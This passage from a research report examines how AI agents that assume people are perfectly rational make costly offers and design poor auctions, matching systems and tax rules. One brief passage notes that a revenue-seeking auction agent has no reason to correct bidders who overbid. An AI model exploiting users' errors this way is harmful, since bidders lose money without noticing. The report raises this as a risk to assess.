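There is little evidence on how language models play this game. *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (Roberts, Moore and Fisher, 2024) gave open models a choice between two claims, 99 and 100, and compared how likely the models were to call each "best" or "worst". With a penalty of 2, the models Solar and Mistral were indifferent. With a penalty of 20, they leaned towards 99. People also make lower claims when the penalty is larger, but a preference for 99 over 100 doesn't show how low either model would go if it could choose any number.

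### Taking too early in the centipede game

The same problem arises in the centipede game, where players take turns. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of the game. In both, the pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. On each turn, a player can pass or take 75 percent of the pot, leaving 25 percent for the other player. If nobody takes, both get nothing in one version and split the pot evenly in the other.

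On the sixth turn, the second player gets 180 by taking, which is more than passing would give in either version. The first player foresees this and prefers taking 150 on the fifth turn to receiving 60 on the sixth. The same argument applies at every earlier turn, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the first player takes 30 on the first turn and leaves the second player 10.

Whether that is a good idea depends on the person who moves next. If the agent passes and the person takes with probability q, the agent gets 20. If the person passes too, the agent can take 90 on the third turn. Passing is therefore better than taking 30 whenever

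20q + 90(1 − q) > 30

This holds if q is below 6/7, or about 86 percent. For example, if half of people take on the second turn, passing earns an average of 55 for the agent and 45 for the person. Taking at once would leave the agent's principal with 25 less and the person with 35 less.

Saponara and colleagues compared eight models with 164 people who played the version that ends in nothing and 162 who played the version that ends in an even split. They prompted the models either to play as a participant or to predict, as an expert, what a participant would choose. The second prompt comes close to asking for a forecast directly. The answers varied more by model than by prompt. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B were almost certain to take on most turns. An agent that expected people to play this way and acted on that forecast would take immediately.

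People's choices were less uniform than the models'. On average, a model's probability of taking differed from the human rate by 32 percentage points in the version that ends in nothing and by 46 points in the version that ends in an even split. But not every model erred towards the equilibrium. GPT-5.1 always passed in the even-split version, while GPT-5.4, released by the same developer less than six months later, always took from the third turn on.

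Two of the models that looked most rational may have misunderstood the game. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B passed less than 23 percent of a comprehension test that Saponara and colleagues took from the human experiment. Gemma did not struggle with the test, so its near-certainty is better evidence that it overestimated people's rationality. The models also answered without reasoning first, and reasoning could change their forecasts. The average gaps fell to 24 and 28 points when Saponara and colleagues told the models how much weight individual participants gave to other people's payoffs.

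### Cooperation with a known last round

In many joint projects, people do each other small favours repeatedly until a fixed end date. If the favours form a prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is never to do any. Nobody gains by helping in the last round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

In a single round, refusing always earns more than cooperating, so a self-interested agent loses nothing by wrongly predicting what a person will do. It can lose when the game repeats. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used a ten-round game that gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a person starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the agent did last. An agent that refuses from the start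 gets 14 points and the person gets 9. If the agent cooperated until the last round and refused only then, it would get 32 and the person 27. Each side loses 18 points because the agent expected the person to refuse from the beginning.

How often people cooperate depends on the setting. In human data that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison, people cooperated in 10 percent of choices when the game had a single round and 21 percent when they knew it would have four. When chance decided after each round whether the game continued, with four rounds expected on average, they cooperated in 38 percent. So in the short games with a known end, an agent that expected people not to cooperate would have been right most of the time.

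Affonso tested 25 models against each other and against fixed programs. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3 percent of choices in every round, as the equilibrium prescribes. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 percent, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth round and dropped to 0 in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, whereas people typically do so only 10 to 20 percent of the time. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models didn't stop cooperating in the last round of a public goods game, even when the instructions pointed out that it was the last. The models differ too much to support a general claim that language models apply backward induction to joint work. No people took part in Affonso's games, and a model that refuses to cooperate from the start may do so regardless of what it expects of others.

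### When there is more than one equilibrium

An agent may also be unable to predict what people will do even when they are perfectly rational. In the battle of the sexes, a couple choose separately between football and ballet. In Akata and colleagues' version, going to football together gives one player 10 points and the other 7, going to ballet together reverses the amounts, and going to different places gives both players nothing. Going to football together and going to ballet together are both Nash equilibria, so an agent that expects its partner to play an equilibrium still has to guess which one.

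In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Let p be the probability that the football fan picks football. The ballet fan then expects 7p from football and 10(1 − p) from ballet, and these are equal when p = 10/17, or about 59 percent. By symmetry, the ballet fan picks ballet 59 percent of the time. They end up in the same place in only 48 percent of rounds and earn 4.1 points each on average. Either would earn 7 points by always giving in to a partner who never changes their mind.

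People who play repeatedly often take turns instead, which gives each of them 8.5 points per round. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a program that took turns. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two met in only half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35. Each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had taken turns too.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 during the game what the program would do next, it correctly predicted the alternation from the fifth round on. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, it predicted correctly from the third. Most of its loss in the later rounds therefore came from failing to act on correct predictions. Asking GPT-4 to predict the program's next move before choosing its own made it start alternating from the fifth round.

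They then tried this prompt with 195 people, who each played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants knew they might face a person or a machine, but all played against GPT-4. Half of the experiment used the ordinary model and half used the version that made a prediction first. In the battle of the sexes, people coordinated more often with the version that predicted, and they scored an estimated 0.74 points higher (95 percent interval 0.32 to 1.15). The agent's side also gained, at least in total, because the two players together earn 17 points when they coordinate and nothing when they don't. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased joint cooperation but made no detectable difference to people's scores.

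This is some of the most direct evidence that changing the agent can help the person it plays with. It doesn't show that the ordinary GPT-4 had overestimated people's rationality, because stubbornness is enough to explain its behaviour, and the prompt may have worked by getting the model to use information it already had. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human, which may have affected how they played.

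Some later models coordinate better, at least with each other. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination in the battle of the sexes by the final round, and GPT-4o reached a moderate level. Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. An agent trained only with copies of itself can learn a private convention, such as always going to football, that works every time in training but fails with a person who expects to take turns.

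In physical tasks, there may be no later rounds to learn from. Roberts and colleagues describe someone carrying a heavy box who asks for help. The helper has to decide at once how hard to lift and push, and the person relies on the helper to choose a combination that fits their own. Several combinations would work if both used the same one. A robot that calculates the most efficient lift and expects the person to have calculated it too may pull the box out of their hands. It could avoid this by announcing which end it will lift and when, which would take a second or two.

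## Rules and markets designed for idealised users

Sometimes an agent sets the rules under which people trade, apply or share. Economists call these rules a mechanism. For example, an auction turns bids into a sale and a price, and an admissions system turns applicants' rankings into places. To design a mechanism, the agent predicts how people would respond to each possible set of rules and picks the set with the best predicted outcome. If it predicts their responses wrongly, it can pick the wrong rules.

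Suppose a clinic's agent can assign appointments in two ways. It can ask patients to rank all the available times, which produces a schedule worth 100 if they rank carefully and 70 if many of them don't. Or it can let patients choose in the order they call, which produces a schedule worth 80 either way. An agent that expects careful rankings picks the first system. If many patients then rank carelessly, the clinic gets a schedule worth 10 less than the second system would have produced.

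An assessor can measure this loss the same way as the loss from a bad offer, by comparing the rules the agent picked with those it would have picked had it predicted people's behaviour correctly. But a person can refuse a bad offer, and the agent then learns that something went wrong. The clinic's patients still get appointments, only less convenient ones, so the clinic may never notice the loss.

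### An auction in which honesty is always safe

Designers often try to make honesty the best policy so that they don't have to predict behaviour. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is a best reply whatever the other participants do. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes the revelation principle, by which, under some conditions, designers lose nothing by considering only mechanisms where honesty is in participants' interest. It also points out that participants' understanding doesn't matter if the mechanism is only a metaphor for everyday trade. Their understanding does matter when they have to submit a real bid or list.

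The standard example is the second-price auction, in which each bidder submits one sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is never worse than any other bid. Suppose it is worth 60 to you. If the highest other bid is 50, every bid above 50 wins and costs you 50, so bidding less than 60 gains you nothing and may lose you the item. If the highest other bid is 80, you can win only by paying 80 for something worth 60 to you.

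*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) notes that this gives rational bidders a reason to be honest. People who don't see that reason may bid more or less than the item is worth to them. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 80 and bids 80, and the second values it at 60. The table shows what happens if the second bidder bids honestly, a little too high, or far too high.

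| | Second bidder bids 60 | Second bidder bids 75 | Second bidder bids 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | First bidder | First bidder | Second bidder |
| Price | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| First bidder's gain | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Second bidder's gain | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Seller's revenue | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Total surplus | 80 | 80 | 60 |

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Consider an item worth 80 to the first bidder, who bids 80, and 60 to the second. If the second bidder bids 90 instead of 60, they win, pay 80 and lose 20. The first bidder misses a gain of 20, the seller earns 20 more, and the total surplus falls by 20. If the second bidder bids 75, the first bidder still wins but pays the seller 15 more, and the total surplus stays the same.

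The seller profits from both mistakes, and so does an auction site that takes a commission. With a 10 percent commission, the site earns 8 instead of 6 when the second bidder bids 90. An agent running the site and trying to raise revenue has no reason to correct the bidder. If it also assumes that bids are honest, it will conclude that the item went to the person who valued it most. An assessor would need other evidence of what the item was worth to the bidders, such as resale prices, to find the error.

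Operators don't profit from every mistake. If the second bidder had bid 40, the seller would have lost 20 and the first bidder would have gained 20.

### Misreports in university and residency matching

Many school, university and residency systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Applicants first apply to their top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until nobody has a new application to make. Because acceptances stay provisional until the end, an applicant who ranks a long shot first doesn't lose their chance at a safer choice. Applicants therefore can't get a better result by misstating their preferences.

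Many applicants still don't rank honestly. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, some of which offered the same place with and without funding. Of 704 lists that included an unfunded place in such a programme, 137 (19 percent) ranked it above the funded one. The applicants were highly educated, and the organisers had told them in several ways that honesty was the best strategy.

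According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, 17 percent of medical students who answered a survey said they had not ranked residency programmes honestly. In an experiment, 1,714 students who had just gone through the real match were paid for good results in a similar matching task, and 23 percent of them misreported their preferences.

The share of applicants who make a mistake is a poor measure of how much they lose. College applicants in Hungary can ask for a tuition waiver at no cost to themselves, but *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11 percent gave up that chance. Between 12.3 and 18.7 percent of these mistakes changed the result, and those that did cost the applicant 6,600 dollars on average. This means that 1.4 to 2.1 percent of all applicants actually lost a waiver, and the average loss over all applicants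 was roughly 90 to 140 dollars. Counting every mistake as a loss of 6,600 dollars would overstate the damage five to eight times.

Other evidence also suggests that most misreports are harmless. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites two sets of field estimates, in which 1 to 20 percent and 2 to 8 percent of obvious misreports harmed the applicant. But field studies can miss less obvious misreports because researchers don't know what applicants really want. They can safely assume that people prefer a funded place to the same place without funding, but not that someone prefers one university to another.

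One applicant's mistake can also benefit another. In an earlier version of the Hungarian study, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2017) found that costly mistakes moved tuition waivers from richer to poorer students and raised the number who went to college. A designer who wanted waivers to go to the students with the best grades would count this as a failure, but one who cared about access to college might not.

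People make these mistakes more often when less is at stake, which is consistent with a quantal response. Shorrer and Sóvágó found that the rate of mistakes quadrupled after a reform made waivers harder to win in some Hungarian programmes. An applicant with almost no chance of a waiver loses little by not asking for one. In *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?*, Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues reviewed several markets and found that people also misreport more often when they expect stronger competition or have lower cognitive ability.

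Some misreports may be deliberate. An applicant who would be very disappointed by a rejection may prefer not to list a dream school. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* develops this explanation and points out that, in experiments, the same person may report honestly or dishonestly depending on their priority score. A simple failure to understand the rules wouldn't explain that switch. The paper argues that confusion and the wish to avoid disappointment both matter in practice. Explaining the rules more clearly could help confused applicants, but it won't make rejection less painful.

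People can report their preferences honestly without understanding the rules. Guillen and Hakimov (2017) had people report their preferences in a matching system where no one can gain by misreporting, both with and without information about what others had chosen. As the circumstances changed, 69 percent failed to play the best strategy. An agent that sees people report honestly under one set of rules can't assume they will do so under another.

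### Rules that make the safe choice easy to see

People designed all of these matching systems, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI designers. But an AI designer that relies on the same guarantee runs the same risk. Tacchetti and colleagues describe RegretNet, a neural network that decides who wins an auction and what they pay. It reproduces the best known designs and earns more than earlier methods in auctions where the best design is unknown. It is trained to find rules under which bidders do best by bidding honestly, so its predicted revenue depends on bidders realising that honesty is their best strategy.

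One answer is to make the best choice easier to recognise. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where someone could depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy.

The second-price auction fails this test. For someone who values the item at 60, the worst result of bidding 60 is losing and gaining nothing, while the best result of bidding 90 is winning at a price near zero and gaining almost 60. They can see that 60 is still the better bid only by comparing the two bids separately for every bid the others might make.

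A clock auction passes this test. The price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the previous bidder dropped out. Someone who values the item at 60 and is still in at 40 gets nothing by leaving, and can't do worse than nothing by staying until 60. Once the price passes 60, staying can only bring a loss or nothing. In the example above, the second bidder would have had to stay in from 60 to 80 to make the same mistake. Kagel and others (1987) found that people in the lab were much more likely to play the best strategy in a clock auction than with sealed bids.

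A designer who expects perfectly rational bidders has no reason to choose the clock auction, because such bidders would produce the same winner and price under both sets of rules, and the clock auction takes longer. Designers who overestimate people's rationality therefore undervalue simplicity.

In matching, the simplest alternative is to let people choose in turn from whatever is left, so each person only has to take the best remaining option. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* cites Li's finding that most mistakes disappear under this rule. But the rule changes who gets what, because the result now depends on the order of choosing. Hospitals, for example, would no longer have a say in which doctors they get.

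Deferred acceptance produces stable matchings, in which no applicant and programme would both rather have each other than what they got. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) shows that designers can't always keep this stability and make honesty obvious. Making honesty obvious doesn't always help, either. Arribillaga and others (2023) devised an obviously strategy-proof way to ration a limited supply, but it didn't improve people's performance in a laboratory test. An assessor has to compare how the alternatives work with real users, including what is lost with each.

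### Tax rates trained on self-interested workers

Designers can't make honesty people's best strategy in every problem. A tax system, for example, has to work even though people change how much they earn in response to it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI planner that learned to set tax rates by trial and error in a simulated economy. Four simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Each learned to maximise its own benefit from money after tax, minus the effort of its labour. The planner learned at the same time, and aimed for a high product of equality and total income. The simulation shared the tax revenue equally among the workers.

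In the simulation, the planner's tax rates scored 16 percent higher than those from the Saez formula, which economists use to derive rates from the distribution of incomes and people's sensitivity to taxes. Equality was 47 percent higher than with no taxes, and total income was 11 percent lower. The planner's rates did well even though the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low income. In a later version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues report that the planner also found the theoretically best tax in simple economies. The method can evidently find good rules for the simulated workers, but whether those rules would suit people depends on how closely people resemble those workers.

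Zheng and colleagues tested this with people recruited online in the United States, who played in groups of four for real money. They compared a tax schedule learned by the planner with the Saez rates, US federal rates and no taxes. They dropped 14 of 125 sessions, mostly because of technical problems or inactive players. In the remaining sessions, the learned schedule balanced equality and income about as well as the Saez rates and significantly better than no taxes. The 16 percent advantage over Saez did not reappear. The learned schedule beat all three alternatives on another measure, which gives more weight to poorer players' welfare.

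Rules trained on self-interested agents can work with people, but Zheng and colleagues had to adjust them first. People earned much less than the simulated workers, partly because they reacted more slowly, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three to keep people in all of them. They also chose the tax schedule from several that had done well in simulation, after finding that some kinds of planner transferred less well to people.

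People also blocked each other's access to wood and stone and trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers did not do. Zheng and colleagues had switched off trading in the human version after failing to find an interface that people could use. Players who can't buy stone have more reason to fight over it, and the researchers think the lack of trading partly explains the behaviour.

The experiment doesn't measure the harm from assuming rational workers, because it includes no planner trained on realistic ones. Such a planner might have done better or found nearly the same rates. Voters might also reject tax rates that work well in the game. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original planner taxed additional income at more than 50 percent at every income level, and at up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes.

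### The same planner with rational and realistic players

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) makes the missing comparison in a version of the public goods game where a planner decides how to divide the common fund. In each round, one of the four players receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The players pay coins into the fund, which grows by 60 percent, and the planner divides it among them. After ten rounds under each of two planners, the players vote for the one they want to play under again.

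Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how about 4,000 people played, then trained a planner to win the votes of these imitations. With new groups of people, the planner won 66 percent of the votes against a rule that divides the fund equally, 61 percent against one that returns players' own contributions with growth, and 54.5 percent against one that pays players according to the share of their coins they contribute. It also won 63 percent against people trained and paid to do the same task.

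Koster and colleagues trained a second planner the same way, but replaced the imitations with rational players. They describe these players as knowing the planner's rules exactly and, after each round, changing their contribution in the direction that would have raised their own earnings if everyone else had contributed the same as before. Of 736 people who voted, 421 (57.2 percent) preferred the planner trained with the imitations.

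The difference came entirely from groups in which players received unequal amounts. In those groups, 350 of 588 people, or about 60 percent, preferred the planner trained on imitations. When everyone received 10 coins, only 71 of 148, or about 48 percent, preferred it. The two planners performed almost identically in that case, so human data would have added little to the rational model.

In unequal groups, the planner trained on rational players paid most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing. The group as a whole earned less than under the other planner, and even the poorer players were worse off.

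For example, suppose four players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute everything. The fund grows from 22 to 35.2 coins, and if the planner gives all of it to the poorer three, each gets 11.7. But the richest player does better by keeping the 10 coins. The fund then grows only from 12 to 19.2, and the others get 6.4 each. If the planner had instead promised the richest player 11 coins for contributing everything, the remaining 24.2 would have given the others about 8.1 each, and all four would have been better off.

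This is the clearest evidence that an AI designer can make people worse off by training on rational players. The flaw in the rational model is less clear. A player who wants only money would also stop contributing if others got the proceeds, so the planner's mistake wasn't simply to overestimate selfishness. The simulated players adjusted their contributions gradually and may have kept contributing longer than real people did. They also looked only at the current round and ignored how others would react, so they had less foresight than fully rational players would.

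Other work suggests that planners don't always need to imitate people. Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner for the same kind of game on simulated players who kept adapting to its rules. It learned to encourage contributions, and its rules also worked with new groups of people.

Imitations of people are trained on behaviour under past rules, so they have to extrapolate when a new rule is very different. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a remedy, HCMD-zero, which starts with random rules, collects people's votes on them, trains imitations and improves the rules, then repeats this with new people. After about seven cycles, it produced rules that were more popular than strong ones designed by people. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that imitations can miss sudden shifts in a whole group, such as when enough people own a telephone that everyone else wants one too. A model of what people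 want might predict such a shift better.

### Later planners and their tests

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Democratic AI, tested a planner that manages a shared pool of resources. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the planner divides some of it among four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, up to the pool's maximum, but the pool can't recover once it is empty.

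A planner that divides the pool equally gives people a reason to keep everything, and only 5 percent of groups under this rule reached the 40th round with all four players still active. A planner that divides it in proportion to what each person last returned gives people a strong reason to return more, but anyone who returns nothing even once gets nothing from then on. Players could return only whole units, so someone whose share fell below one unit had to return nothing and was permanently excluded. No group under this rule finished with all four players active. The rule might suit players who never make mistakes, but it gives real people no way to recover from one.

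Koster and colleagues trained their planner on imitations of people. It learned to exclude players who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, and then to bring them back with a generous offer. New groups of people earned about 150 percent more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules, and their earnings were more equal. Other groups played three games in a row under a retrained version of the planner, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third, so the benefit didn't disappear as people learned the rules.

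The researchers then wrote a simple rule that behaves much like the planner. It pays people roughly in proportion to what they returned until the pool is almost full, and then divides the pool more equally. People earned about as much as under the original planner and slightly less than under the retrained one, but earnings were more equal than under either. People clearly preferred the simple rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. They may have preferred it partly because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked, but for the AI planner described only its goal.

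This experiment shows that rules trained on realistic players can work well, but it doesn't show how much the realism contributed, because it didn't include a planner trained on rational players. The imitations predicted people's results accurately, even under the simple rule, which was not in their training data. All the participants came from Britain and the United States.

Other recent projects try to replace the idealised user. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) has a planner infer each participant's hidden skills or preferences from their behaviour, instead of assuming that everyone is alike. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) concerns people who estimate house prices, see an AI's prediction and then revise their estimates. It trains a model of these revisions on data from 197 people and evaluates the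 resulting rules on data from another 87. The same houses may appear in both sets, so the evaluation tests whether the rules suit new people but not new kinds of house.

Language models have also begun to design rules. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model sets taxes in a simulated economy, increasing equality without much loss of output. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models as the taxpayers too. Each receives an invented biography and decides how much to work. They are meant to be imperfectly rational, like people, but a biography doesn't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues found that language models predicted people would choose between gambles far more rationally than they do. A planner trained on taxpayers with the same bias would learn rules suited to people more rational than real ones. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource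 games* (2026) extends the shared-pool problem to networks in which each participant deals only with neighbours, again with simulated players.

The planners that researchers have tested on groups of real people learned by trial and error in small games, and none was a language model. The evidence on rules designed by language models so far comes from simulations, whose results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. An assessor can check the resemblance before any rule takes effect by giving a few hundred people the same choices as the simulated users and comparing the answers.

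## Working out who pays

The table shows what the principal, the counterpart, third parties, and the company that provides the agent or operates the marketplace gain or lose from a wrong forecast in the main cases. The single offers use the invented acceptance curve, and the opening offer of 16 comes from the three-stage game that Fu and colleagues ran. The claim of 2 is the equilibrium of Basu's traveller's dilemma, the bids repeat the auction example, and the shared fund illustrates the planner that Koster and colleagues trained on rational players. Each number is the difference from the result with a correct forecast (in the auction, with honest bids), so a minus sign means a loss.

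| What happens | Principal | Counterpart | Third parties | Provider or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent offers 10 out of 100 instead of 40 | −30 | −35 | Lose whatever depended on the deal | No direct effect |
| Agent offers 60 instead of 40 (the opposite error) | −17 | +22 | Gain slightly, as more deals succeed | No direct effect |
| Agent opens with 16 instead of 40, then accepts a counteroffer | −20 | −12 | Wait longer for the deal | No direct effect |
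| Agent claims 2 instead of 96 against a person who claims 97 | −94 | −94 | Airline: +188 | No direct effect |
| Bidder in a sealed-bid auction bids 90 for an item worth 60 to them | Seller: +18 | Two bidders: −20 each | None | Auction site: +2 |
| Planner gives most of a shared fund to the poorer players | None | Richest player: −1, the others: −1.7 each | None | No direct effect |

Araujo and Uhlig's estimates of the payoff that models give up belong only in the first column. The last column is mostly empty because a provider that charges for each negotiation collects its fee whether or not the deal succeeds. It loses only if dissatisfied customers leave.

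Automation multiplies these amounts. Liang and Xu point out that agents let firms negotiate with suppliers they could never afford to deal with one by one, so systematic errors affect as many contracts as the gains do. If an agent makes the 10-dollar offer to 5,000 suppliers, its principal loses about 150,000 dollars and the suppliers together lose about 175,000.

### A market with some miscalibrated agents

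In a mixed population, a person doesn't know what kind of proposer they will meet. Suppose a share s of the proposers are miscalibrated agents that offer 10, and everyone else offers 40. A responder averages 3 dollars from an offer of 10 and 38 from an offer of 40, so beforehand they can expect

38(1 − s) + 3s = 38 − 35s

| Share of miscalibrated agents | Responders' average | Proposers' average | Both together |
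|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 57 | 95 |
| 20% | 31 | 51 | 82 |
| 50% | 20.5 | 42 | 62.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 | 30 |

Among proposers, only the principals of the miscalibrated agents lose money, and the others still earn 57. Responders can't choose whom they meet, so they all share the risk.

Well-calibrated proposers start to lose too if responders can leave. Suppose a responder can get a guaranteed 25 dollars elsewhere and cares only about the average payoff. They will stay away once s exceeds 37 percent, because the average payoff from bargaining, 38 − 35s, is then less than 25 dollars. A firm that would have offered them 40 dollars loses the deal because of other firms' agents.

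The calculation assumes that people's willingness to accept low offers stays the same. If they got used to such offers and more than 63 percent accepted 10 dollars, offering 10 would be the better choice for every proposer. The agents' forecast would have come true, and at 64 percent acceptance responders would average 6.40 dollars instead of 38. The evidence on whether this could happen is mixed. Cooper and Dutcher found that experienced responders refuse low offers more often, but in the last rounds in Osaka, people accepted low offers from GPT-5.4 more readily than from each other.

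### Whether the error corrects itself

There is a good argument that such an agent won't last, because it costs its principal 30 dollars per bargain, more than half of what the principal could have earned. A firm that notices will replace it. If the new agent offers 40 dollars, the counterparts also get their 35 dollars back, even though nobody was looking after their interests.

This works only if the principal can see what it missed. The agent's records show that 70 percent of its offers failed and that it earned 27 dollars on average, but not that offers of 40 would have earned 57. To find that out, the principal has to try those offers or learn from someone who has. About 17 bargains with each offer would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A retailer with thousands of suppliers can easily run that test, but someone whose agent sells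 one used car every five years can't.

Principals also correct an agent for their own benefit. If 70 percent of people accepted 10 dollars, offering 10 would earn 63 on average, more than the 57 from offering 40. An agent that offered 10 would then be forecasting correctly, but responders would average 7 dollars instead of 38. In the auction, the seller and the site profit from overbidding, so neither has a reason to change the rules unless bidders start leaving for another site.

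*Project Deal* (2026), a trial at the AI company Anthropic, suggests that people may not notice their own losses. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees had agents buy and sell their belongings. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees then exchanged goods on the terms reached in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

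For the same item, sellers got $2.68 more on average with Opus than with Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The participants rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could compare their results from all four markets, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. The agents bargained only with each other, so the trial doesn't measure errors in predicting how people behave, but it suggests that people might keep an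 agent that loses them money.

A small percentage increase in price is even harder to notice. In simulated consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more. That would be $400 on a $20,000 car, but a buyer who sees only the final price has nothing to compare it with.

Principals who do notice a bad result may wrongly blame their instructions or the model. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes a market in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and some people were much better than others at writing instructions. In Anthropic's trial, however, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction. A disappointed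 principal might therefore rewrite the instructions or replace the model without fixing the problem.

### Who is more exposed

People with strong fairness norms lose the most money from low offers. Someone who refuses the $10 loses $40, while someone who accepts it loses $30. Because norms differ between societies, the same agent can do more damage in one society than in another. In simulations of small-scale societies by González Bonorino and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was more self-interested when playing a Machiguenga or Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, than when playing an Aché, who share their catch equally.

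People also judge an agent that acts for someone more strictly than they judge a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked participants how appropriate various choices were and paid them for matching the most common answer, a standard way to measure norms. In a representative British sample, 1,153 people judged ways of splitting 10 pounds with someone who couldn't refuse. They rated an even split the most appropriate, whether it was made by a person or by a language model on a person's behalf. But they rated 8 of the 11 possible splits lower when the model made them, including the even one. The gap was largest, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, when the other person got 4 pounds. Someone who delegates to an agent may therefore lose some goodwill, even if the agent is fair.

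In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a model than from a person, but the difference was significant only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. There was no clear difference for low offers, so these judgments are no reason to expect people to refuse an agent's 10-dollar offer more often than a person's. People may still not do what they consider appropriate. Students in Osaka refused fewer of GPT-5.4's offers when another student stood to gain.

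Risk-averse people can lose when an agent misjudges its own principal. Suppose an agent can get its principal either a sure 4 dollars or a 50 percent chance of 10 dollars, and the principal values the gamble at only 3 dollars. An agent that assumes the principal wants to maximise expected money takes the gamble, because it is worth 5 dollars on average. The agent records an expected gain of 1 dollar, but by the principal's valuation the choice leaves them 1 dollar worse off. An agent that relied on GPT-4o's step-by-step forecasts in Liu and colleagues' experiment would usually make this choice.

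An agent could greatly help people who find the calculations hard, but it could also put them at great risk. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used, with optional help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who reported more mental effort earned slightly less, and those who wanted AI help in future games had found the games more demanding than those who didn't. If people who struggle are the most likely to delegate, they are also the most likely to suffer from an agent's mistakes, and they may be the least able to spot those mistakes.

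People who bargain without an agent don't necessarily lose. In one of the games, players could let the model act for them on any turn. Those who never let it make an offer earned 21.6 percent more than players in earlier games without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. The model may have helped them by proposing better trades on behalf of other players. But the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and good negotiators may have preferred to play for themselves. That preference seems likely to explain at least part of the difference. In games where the model only gave advice, its proposals led to about as many trades, but players who ignored it did no better than players in the earlier games.

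*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that richer people could use better agents to dominate poorer people. It also argues that agents could reduce another inequality by weakening the power of online platforms over their users.

### When careful users gain from careless ones

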